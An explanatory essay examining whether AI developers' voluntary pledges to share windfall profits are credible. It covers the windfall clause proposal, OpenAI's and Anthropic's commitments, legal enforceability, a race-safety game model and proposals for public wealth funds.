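# Can AI developers' voluntary pledges to share windfall profits be relied on?

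## What AI companies have promised and what makes a promise binding

Windfall pledges are promises by artificial intelligence (AI) companies, or by the people who own and run them, to share much of the gain with the public if AI makes them extraordinarily rich. In this debate, a windfall means profits so large that a firm could earn them only through an economically transformative advance in AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have made the best-known pledges. Some of these are terms in investor contracts, some are website announcements, and some are really requests that a government pass a law.

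The sums at stake are already large. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the Associated Press reporter Pollard (2026) cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

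These pledges are hard to judge because they concern money that companies only intend to give. A pledge is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so becomes costly, and most of these pledges have not yet cost the companies much.

### Why a few firms might earn a windfall, and why they promised early

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that software able to think and learn will do more and more of the work people now do, shifting power from labor to capital. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) notes that a small part of the population owns most capital. Unless someone intervenes, automation could therefore give shareholders a larger share of national income and workers a smaller one.

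This explains why owners in general might gain, but the argument that a handful of AI companies would do so also depends on high costs of entry. OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and the law professor Lévesque (2026) writes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the cost of training and running AI systems keeps rising. If only a few firms can afford this, they may be able to charge far more than their services cost to run. *Democratising AI* (2023) raises the prospect of a few major labs monopolising windfall profits.

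AI companies may never earn a windfall to share. Altman expects AI to push prices down sharply. If competition pushes AI companies' own prices down to cost, the gain goes to their customers and no company earns a windfall. Anthropic has not earned one yet. Lévesque cites its disclosure of a $1.26 billion operating loss on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to commit before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall, because an unlikely obligation is cheap. If a company has a one in a hundred chance of owing $100 billion, the expected cost of its promise is $1 billion. Once the profits are in sight, the same promise costs the full amount, and shareholders have strong reason to resist it.

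The companies had their own reasons for making these pledges. In 2019 OpenAI was still a nonprofit that needed outside capital, and a limit on investors' returns let it raise money while reserving the largest gains for its mission. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that executives at both companies now describe sharing as a necessary response to the disruption AI may bring to people's work. There is also a political motive. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that people who keep their standard of living are less likely to demand drastic measures. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote, sees Anthropic's latest pledge as the company "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". Pledges made for these reasons can still be sincere, but the motives do mean that a company gains much of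 the goodwill when it announces a pledge, perhaps years before it has to pay.

The promises have come in two bursts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a windfall clause in a 2014 book, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry. In March 2019 OpenAI adopted a return cap, which limits an investor's total return to a multiple of the sum invested. O'Keefe and colleagues posted their paper on the windfall clause that December and published a full report in early 2020. In March 2021 Altman published his essay proposing a national fund that would pay every American adult a yearly dividend. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund, which would hold shares or other assets for a population and pay out or spend the returns. In June Fortune reported Senator Bernie Sanders's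 plan for a government stake in AI companies that would pay people $1,000 a year. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

### Five kinds of promise

A contractual clause commits a company to donate a set share of its profits above a very high threshold. The model is the windfall clause, which outside researchers proposed for companies to sign. Its percentage rises as a company's profits grow relative to the world economy.

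A return cap limits how much investors can receive. Under OpenAI's 2019 terms, someone who put $1 million into the first round could receive at most $100 million, and the nonprofit owned any returns beyond such caps. Lawyers and economists call this a residual claim, the right to the money left over once everyone with a capped or fixed claim has been paid. It may be worth nothing for decades and later account for nearly all of the company's value.

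Companies can also hand over shares. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company after the recapitalization, a stake then worth about $130 billion according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund that it owns. Shares have value as soon as investors expect future profits, so a pledge of shares can be worth billions while a company is still losing money and would owe nothing under a pledge based on profits.

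Anthropic's seven co-founders have made a personal pledge to give away 80% of their equity. In late October 2026, Sataua (2026) estimated that the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price. Less than a month later, when the company listed, the Associated Press put it at $112 billion, although the pledge itself had not changed. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that the pledges are voluntary, revocable and not legally binding.

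Finally, company leaders call for laws that would bind every firm. Altman's essay proposed a tax that large companies would pay in their own shares. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's 2026 plan for a public wealth fund would draw part of the fund's starting money from AI companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers its ideas as a starting point for others to refine or choose among "through the democratic process". A law would give the public a stronger claim than any company announcement could, but until one passes, calling for a tax creates no obligation to pay it.

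### The legal bodies involved

A nonprofit has no owners and must use whatever it earns or receives for its stated purpose. In the United States, a charitable nonprofit usually pays no income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Private foundations, such as those Bill Gates and Michael Dell set up, must also pay out at least 5% of their endowment's value each year.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both take this form. Such a company can sell shares and pay dividends, and the law does not require it to give away any particular fraction of its profits. Anthropic points out, in an account of its own governance, that under corporate law only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. The public-benefit form does not extend those rights to the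 people the stated purpose is meant to help, nor does it give them a share of the profits.

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a private entity whose owners decide by agreement how to run it and are not ordinarily personally liable for its debts. Mark Zuckerberg chose an LLC for his philanthropy, and Anthropic chose one for its fund. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, an LLC is exempt from the 5% payout rule, discloses less than a foundation, and can pay individuals directly in ways that a 501(c)(3) charity cannot. They also note that Anthropic gets no immediate tax deduction and can claim one only when the shares move to a public charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the freedom to move between different forms of giving as the reason for choosing an LLC.

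An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. Attorneys general matter to windfall pledges because they supervise charities for the public and can go to court when a charity misuses its assets. Before OpenAI completed its recapitalization, it spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Its board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made several changes as a result of the talks. An attorney general probably has less power over shares held by an LLC that a for-profit company owns, because no charity has received those shares yet.

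### Five tests of a pledge

A pledge's legal form gives some indication of how binding it is, but two pledges in the same form can differ in almost every term that matters. Five questions reveal the differences. Is the trigger defined? Is the amount fixed? Have the assets left the company's control? Can someone outside the company enforce the pledge? Is it hard to amend? An imaginary AI company, Larch, can illustrate all five.

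A promise to share profits needs a clear trigger, meaning an event that turns the promise into an obligation and that outsiders can tell has happened. Suppose an AI company promises to share its gains "once AI has transformed the economy". Nobody can say exactly when that happens, so the company's directors could sincerely claim every year that it hasn't happened yet. If the company instead promises to pay in any year when its audited profits pass $200 billion, an accountant can determine whether it has to pay.

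The wording of the amount matters. Larch might offer "up to 10%" of its profits above that line, and it could then keep the promise by paying nothing, which a flat 10% would not allow. A pledge of a set number of shares also commits the company to a definite amount, although the shares' dollar value will change with the market.

If Larch moved a tenth of its shares into an LLC that it owns outright, it would still control them. Its board could keep the shares there for thirty years, or sell them and spend the money on something else. If Larch instead gave the shares to an independent charity, a later board that changed its mind would have to ask for them back, and the charity would have to refuse.

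Enforcement depends on who holds a right against the company. If Larch signs a contract to pay a hospital charity and then withholds the money, the charity can sue. If Larch only announced the plan on its website, a laid-off worker who had counted on a payment would probably fail in court because she would lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim.

The question of who can amend the promise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose Larch's agreements cap investors' returns at 20 times their money and send the rest to a charity, but also let the board and a majority of investors rewrite the cap. While returns are low, nobody bothers to change it. When returns approach 20 times, everyone with a vote stands to gain by removing it. Requiring the charity's consent would make the cap much harder to remove, as long as Larch's own directors don't run the charity.

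One serious weakness can make a pledge unreliable even if its other terms are strong. A precise trigger and a fixed amount, for example, are worth little if the directors can delete both at their next meeting. But a pledge can also be too strict, because nobody knows yet which workers or countries AI will hurt most, and a company that fixed every detail now might commit its money to the wrong use. This uncertainty is a fair reason to allow some discretion, meaning a company's freedom to decide whether, when, how much and to whom it gives. It is a much better reason to leave the recipients open than to leave the sum open. A well-drafted pledge could fix the sum and let an independent body choose the recipients later.

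People who accept all five tests can still disagree about what to do. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that advance commitments can work if firms sign enforceable terms while a windfall is still unlikely and the promise costs little. The companies' leaders see sharing that they design and run themselves as the practical route, because it can begin without legislation and the shares they set aside gain value as the business grows. Critics on the democratic side answer that only a share set by law counts as a public claim, because a company that gives at its own discretion can also decline to give.

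## The windfall clause: a promise made before the profits exist

The most detailed plan for a windfall pledge came from outside researchers, before any AI company had large profits. It built on a suggestion in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom started from what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company can endorse that principle without committing any money, but the windfall clause would turn it into a contract.

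O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the details of the windfall clause at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, in a report partly funded by OpenAI. They presented the clause as a subject for debate and said they were "not very confident" that firms should adopt it.

### The case for signing early

A company that earned more than 1% of world output would be one of the most powerful organizations on earth, and could spend heavily to defeat a new tax or fight a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want firms to agree on terms before any of them knows which will have to pay. At that stage each firm could also gain from a sharing rule, because a rival may be the one that gets rich.

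O'Keefe and colleagues also estimate that an early promise would cost a company little. They imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe about $488 billion every year for ever. They discount each payment by 10% for every year of delay, because money owed four decades from now has little effect on a company's decisions today. That makes all the payments together worth about $65 billion today. Since the company has only a 1% chance of owing them, the expected cost is $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

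That estimate depends heavily on the windfall being distant and unlikely. If the same windfall were ten years away and had a 10% chance of arriving, the expected cost would be about $170 billion. A board could hardly justify spending that much on good publicity. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason. Their 2019 figure is probably a poor guide to what a leading AI company would give up by signing now.

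The company would benefit from the day it signed. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. The two groups of firms may have differed in other ways too, but AI researchers are so expensive that even a much smaller effect would be worth having.

A clause might also make governments less inclined to seize or heavily tax a successful company. In 1946, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalization. It had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. The governor turned down the check because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

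As a contract, the clause can direct money to people anywhere, which a national tax can't easily do. If the United States taxed an American company's windfall, most of the money would probably go to Americans, even though people in many other countries may lose their jobs to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxation and don't intend the clause to replace it, but they argue that a contract is easier to get because it takes one willing company rather than a political majority.

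### How the clause would work

The clause compares a company's yearly profit before income tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. A fixed dollar threshold would mean much less in an economy that AI had made several times larger. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall, and they found no company that had ever reached it. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of gross world product. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above 0.1%.

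Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. If P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄ stand for the profit that falls within each of those brackets, in that order, the company owes:

Obligation = (0 × P₁) + (0.01 × P₂) + (0.20 × P₃) + (0.50 × P₄)

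Suppose world output is $120 trillion, a round figure close to its current level, and a company earns 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.08 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
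| Total | | $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion |

The company would give away about 10.5% of its profit. The payment would equal roughly 40% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. Divided equally among everyone alive, it would come to about $30 each.

The higher rates apply only to profit above each line, so the company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar it earns and has no reason to hold its profits down to avoid a sudden jump in what it owes. The share owed also stays small until profits are very large. A company that earned exactly 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion, would owe $10.8 billion, which is less than 1% of its profit.

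That 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives away, but a firm that has made these small payments for years would struggle to persuade a court that it never meant to be bound by the clause. The people handling the money would also get some practice before the sums became huge.

The company would sign its contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues describe several possible distributors. Experts in fields such as public health and economics could run a global fund that pays for the projects that do the most good per dollar. To guard against favoritism, the fund could bar them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries. Another possibility is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Or an oversight board of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected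 representatives could finance teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

This is the least finished part of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to be effective, accountable and legitimate in the eyes of the public, but they would also consider giving companies some influence over the spending, to make them more willing to sign.

A single company could adopt the clause without waiting for a government or its rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would treat the promise as binding, particularly if the distributor had relied on it to set up programs, though who could sue over a breach is a separate problem. They would also let a company ask an independent body to release it from the clause if a suitable tax took its place. They think a well-designed global tax would qualify and a badly designed national one would not, but concede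 that this distinction would be very hard to write into a contract.

### Whether directors may sign it

Directors must act in their company's best interests, so a shareholder might well object to a promise that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated.

Delaware law allows corporations to make charitable gifts. Under the business judgment rule, its courts generally don't second-guess decisions that directors made carefully and in good faith. A gift must still be reasonable in size, and judges have looked to the federal tax code for guidance, which lets a company deduct gifts worth up to 10% of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on the point, the court approved a company's gift to a museum without settling the parties'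 dispute over whether it was worth 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%.

The $250.8 billion payment in the example above would slightly exceed the 10% guideline, and the payment from a larger windfall would exceed it by far more. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should look at what the directors could expect the clause to cost when they signed it. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. It would have been absurd for a company of that size to pay him $5.3 billion, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them, and a court would judge the board by that earlier value.

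Shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to bring a claim, and later payments under the contract wouldn't restart that period. Even if a shareholder proved that the directors had breached their duty, O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a court would refuse to cancel the contract where the distributor had done nothing wrong.

*The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that the law could change and that courts are more likely than usual to depart from precedent when a contract is this novel. It also considers that a company might lawfully sign the clause but be unable to lawfully pay under it. It argues that courts should reject that result, because directors often make decisions that turn out badly, but no court has ruled on a contract of this kind.

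More importantly, the defense works only while a windfall is remote. O'Keefe and colleagues say that signing would not in itself breach the directors' duty "unless windfall profits were imminent". A company that waits until a windfall is near therefore faces a higher cost and a weaker legal position. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, probably have more room because of their duty to a public purpose.

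### A model of companies racing to build AI

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it could also make AI development safer. They added the clause to an existing game-theoretic model of firms competing to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly.

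In the model, each firm has a capability, which determines how fast it could work if it ignored safety. Each firm then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. A firm that chooses less safety is therefore more likely to win, but a disaster is also more likely if it does.

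Firms also care who wins. The model includes a number called enmity, *e*, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for a firm compared with a disaster. At 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad. If *s* is the winner's safety level, the expected payoffs are:

Winner: *s*

Each loser: (1 − *e*) × *s*

Under a windfall clause the winner gives away a share of the prize, *t*. How firms feel about that depends on where the money goes, and Bova and colleagues capture this with "donation enmity", *d*. When donation enmity is 0, a firm values a donated dollar as much as a dollar of its own winnings. When it is 1, the firm considers the donation no better than a disaster. The payoffs become:

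Winner: (1 − *t* × *d*) × *s*

Each loser: [(1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)] × *s*

Winning and losing firms get the same value from the donated profits, so the clause narrows the difference in value between winning and losing, which gives firms less reason to skimp on safety.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above its nearest rival's, enmity is 0.5, and everyone's capability is public. The leader does best by choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the firms have pledged half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, the leader's best safety level rises to 0.64. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.51, even though it keeps only half the prize, because disaster is much less likely.

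Bova and colleagues found that firms would gain from joining in a wide range of cases. In their central example, with two firms, pledging the entire windfall leaves both better off on average as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. Firms become more willing to join as the race gets more dangerous, for instance when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer. In the most dangerous races, a firm would accept donations it dislikes more than a rival's victory.

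They then asked whether firms that joined early, before anyone knew who was ahead, would want to withdraw once each firm's capability became public. They concluded that firms would rarely want to, although the leader would like to weaken the terms.

That conclusion looks too strong even under the model's own assumptions. A firm with a large enough lead can be fully safe without any clause, so the clause only costs it money. The leader is also the firm most likely to owe the money, and it often has the most reason to leave. In the central example, where the two firms' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader has a large enough lead about 56% of the time. If the firms had pledged their whole windfall and donation enmity was 0.4, the leader would be better off without the clause about 72% of the time.

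The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues recognize that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but they argue that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. However, the game ends when someone wins, so it has no stage at which the winner, no longer at risk of disaster, decides whether to hand over the money.

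The size of the pledge matters too. In the model, large safety gains come from pledges of half the prize or more. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, a company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give up about 10.5% of its profits. In the example above, a pledge of that size would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.40 to about 0.43. The brackets might raise a great deal of money, but the model gives little reason to expect them to slow a race.

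### Gains that never count as profit

A clause based on profit depends on what a company reports as profit. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova calls profits "pliable" and judges the original clause probably insufficient, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits. She is sympathetic to the proposal, having been a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which grew out of it.

Shifting profits is the easiest of these to deal with. The clause could count the profits of the whole group, including subsidiaries that never signed, wherever it earned them. American companies have often delayed tax by keeping earnings abroad, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a contract needn't copy the tax rules that allowed this. A company also couldn't lawfully pay everything out to shareholders first, because it may pay dividends only from what remains after it has accounted for its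 debts. If it sold its AI to a firm that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

The reply about sales assumes that the seller knows how valuable its technology is. A company might license away an early system, or swap it for shares, years before anyone realized how much it would earn. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis that its author shelved in 2023, raises this problem and adds that English courts have tended to read duties of good faith narrowly. It recommends writing specific prohibitions into the contract, such as a ban on transferring certain technology without notifying the distributor.

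Reinvestment is harder to police because it is often sensible. A company that spends its revenue on research, staff and computing power may report little profit for years while its value rises sharply. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, have become very rich while the company was running at a loss, and the clause would not have required it to pay anything. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to be free to reinvest prudently, and they leave the accounting rules to later work.

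O'Keefe and colleagues mention alternatives that would capture some of this gain. The obligation could depend on the company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. It could avoid this by paying in new shares, which would give the distributor a claim on future profits and spread the cost among the existing owners.

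No version of the clause captures gains that competition passes on to customers as lower prices. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, since they meant the clause only for a future in which profits are concentrated in a few firms. But a translator who loses her job to AI may still need help even if AI services are cheap, because lower prices don't replace a salary. Yelizarova expects much of the value to go to chipmakers, cloud providers and large companies that use AI to replace workers. A clause signed only by AI developers wouldn't cover those companies' profits either.

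### Rivals who don't sign, and races to win

An investor choosing between two similar AI companies would prefer the one that hadn't promised away part of its profits, so the clause could move capital toward the firms least willing to share. O'Keefe and colleagues call this concern valid and say the project may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives prove unavoidable. They suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors preferred shares with an earlier claim on the profits. That would protect the company's ability to raise money, but the public would be paid after those investors.

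Bova and colleagues avoid the problem by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, but competition law might be an obstacle. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that British regulators could see a widely advertised, industry-wide clause as coordination that restricts competition, which would make the contracts void. The paper considers this unlikely but still recommends that signatories avoid heavily publicizing their commitment or urging rivals to join. A company that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill that is supposed to be its reason for signing.

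In the EA Forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) argued that the clause might make companies race harder. One reader illustrated the argument with numbers, and Larks accepted the summary. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and so has a claim to 10% of its profits. A clause that gives away half the profits cuts that claim to 5%, but the executive may then also decide which charitable causes receive the donated half. The executive couldn't spend that money on personal luxuries, but for someone whose main ambitions are political or philanthropic, controlling it may be nearly as good as personal wealth. Rivals who dislike those ambitions would have even more reason to try to win the race themselves.

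Another reader objected that every distributor in the 2020 report would be outside the company's control. Larks replied that the criticism was of how companies would carry out the idea, and that management would have wide discretion over how to set up the recipient.

Larks reaches the opposite conclusion from Bova and colleagues, largely because they make different assumptions about who likes the donations. In Bova and colleagues' model, every firm has the same donation enmity, so the winner and the losers value the donated money equally. Larks describes a winner who chooses the causes and rivals who strongly dislike them. The donations then do little to console the losers, and the clause no longer narrows the gap between winning and losing. The choice of distributor therefore affects safety as well as fairness. Larks suggests that firms agree on the same beneficiaries in advance, for example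 by promising equal cash payments to everyone. An independent distributor could also work if the winning company's management had no say in appointing it.

### No known signatory

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had made such a promise and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out. The closest thing at a major company was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. The lack of signatories fits O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that firms would become less willing to sign as a windfall came closer, but it may also mean that nobody with influence over the companies pressed them to.

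The Windfall Trust has developed further than the clause that was supposed to fund it. In the 2020 report, the name referred to the proposed trust with every living person as a beneficiary. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a page for a recorded talk by Yelizarova, describes it as a body that would manage the money from windfall clauses and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, was turning the project into a separate organization.

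The trust has since moved toward working with governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the trust offers to help develop economic preparedness plans for individual countries. Yelizarova still wants a dividend for everyone in the world, but she looks beyond voluntary profit-sharing to fund it. Her options include public stakes in AI firms, taxes on capital income, and a fee that large companies would pay for access to advanced AI if they automated away much of their workforce.

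OpenAI's charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, is also interested in public measures. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the proposals worth studying, alongside public wealth funds and a shift in taxation from labor to capital.

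## The company leaders' case for public wealth funds

A company can adopt a windfall clause on its own, but Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have mostly argued for a public claim on the whole AI industry's gains, which only a government could create. Altman wants citizens to own shares, while Amodei leans toward taxes and individual investment accounts.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

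If AI shifts power from labor to capital, as Altman expects, taxing wages will do less to reduce inequality. In his 2021 essay, he concludes that governments should tax companies and land, which he expects to remain valuable, and make every citizen a part-owner.

His American Equity Fund would collect two taxes. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in their own shares, most easily by issuing new ones. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive shares and cash each year to use as they liked, but the law would stop them from selling or borrowing against future payments.

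To estimate the payout, Altman started with American companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in value in a decade. He then subtracted 15%, because the tax would make them less attractive to own. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly the $13,500 that Altman estimated for each of 250 million adults. By the same calculation, only about $5,000 of that would be cash, so someone who had lost her job would probably have to sell the shares to pay her rent.

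The estimate also assumes that the full tax rate applies after ten years. Altman would phase the taxes in, and they would reach 2.5% only when the economy had grown by 50% since the law passed. He notes that the last 50% increase took 13 years, but he expects AI to make growth much faster. If growth doesn't speed up, the payments in year ten would be smaller than $13,500.

Altman prefers shares to a tax on profits partly because, as Yelizarova also argues, companies can hide or shift their profits. Shares would also let citizens benefit, as investors do, when the share price rises. A company that gave up a 2.5% stake in itself every year would have handed over about 22% after ten years. Altman thanks Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the report on the windfall clause, for reviewing drafts of the essay.

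Altman admits that a company might pay its money out to shareholders instead of investing it, to lower its taxable value. Some firms might also stay private if only listed ones paid, so he would tax private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue too, letting the tax build up for a few years and eventually accepting cash. To stop voters from awarding themselves ever larger payments, he suggests a constitutional amendment that limits the tax rate.

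He doesn't say who would run the fund or who would vote its shares before citizens received them. The fund would also pay only Americans.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of a longer paper, lists a Public Wealth Fund alongside proposals such as portable benefits and audits of the most capable AI models. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. That would be a large change, because the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

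The fund could invest in AI companies and in the many firms that adopt their products, then pay the returns directly to citizens. A fund that held only AI developers' shares would miss the gains that Yelizarova expects other companies to make.

OpenAI's 2026 paper leaves the fund's starting money to later talks between policymakers and AI companies. It specifies no amount, rate or governing body. Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, fills in the rate with Altman's proposed 2.5% tax on company value, but the paper doesn't adopt that figure.

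If income shifts from wages to profits, the payroll taxes that support programs such as Social Security will bring in less. OpenAI suggests relying more on capital for tax revenue, perhaps through higher taxes on the largest capital gains, on corporate income or on sustained returns from AI. It also raises the possibility of taxes related to automated labor, and concedes that the gains from AI may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". It doesn't connect any of these taxes to the wealth fund.

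Gardels judged the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything American policymakers had produced. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, was much less impressed, and noted that the paper appeared while OpenAI faced growing competition and pressure from a coming share sale. OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000.

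The paper does not specify who pays or how much. It's reasonable for an early paper to leave details open, but without these, nobody can work out what OpenAI itself would give up.

### Amodei's taxes and capital accounts

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers AI policy broadly, from testing dangerous models to drug approval. On the economy, Amodei worries about very fast growth combined with extreme inequality. Governments have usually had to weigh redistribution against growth. He argues that if AI makes growth easy, the hard part will be finding a way for everyone to share in it.

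His first measures are better data on job losses and incentives for employers to keep workers. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he expects many people to need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, but he doesn't specify which companies are relevant or what they would owe. He doesn't propose a wealth fund, and he mentions universal capital accounts in only one sentence.

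Anthropic (2026) developed the accounts in an economic policy framework that it published with the essay. The framework matches policies to three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. Anthropic would introduce capital accounts at the lowest level. The federal government already puts money into investment accounts for newborn children. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them to young people entering work and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. Account holders could withdraw money to retrain or move, and shares in AI companies could partly fund the accounts.

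Anthropic wants to start early because the accounts need time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 takes about ten years to double, so an account that opens in the year someone loses her job will barely help her. Anthropic accepts this and says unemployment insurance and other income support must accompany the accounts.

Anthropic lists wealth funds only for the highest level of disruption, as one of several options to study. Others include levies on AI use, which the government could base on revenue, computing power or tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that level of disruption. It had also included wealth funds in an earlier list of ideas, but warned that the list didn't necessarily represent its positions.

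In the framework, Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and that AI companies with transformative returns have an obligation to see that those returns are broadly shared. It doesn't define a fair share, so the statement amounts to a promise not to object to some future tax.

### The offer of a stake to the US government

Altman first pitched a government stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Semafor reported that he had in mind a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children.

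The pitch became public in early June 2026, the same month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy, also payable in shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's offer at 1% to 5% and describes the shares as a donation. Most other reports give 5%, which The Fulcrum valued at about $42.6 billion. It estimated that 5% stakes from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would total about $800 billion.

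President Trump liked the idea. On 5 June he spoke of giving the public pieces of the companies, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He predicted that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. He planned to meet AI executives and promised that "the public will become very rich", according to the British magazine Prospect.

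Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund). By mid-June the administration had made no decision and the meeting with executives hadn't happened, according to Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. Semafor also reported that most of the industry, apart from OpenAI, remained very hard to persuade.

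Anthropic's framework overlapped with the plan, since it supported using AI companies' shares to fund capital accounts. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have offered the government a stake. Its relations with Washington were also poor in June, when US export controls forced it to disable its two newest models worldwide for most of the month.

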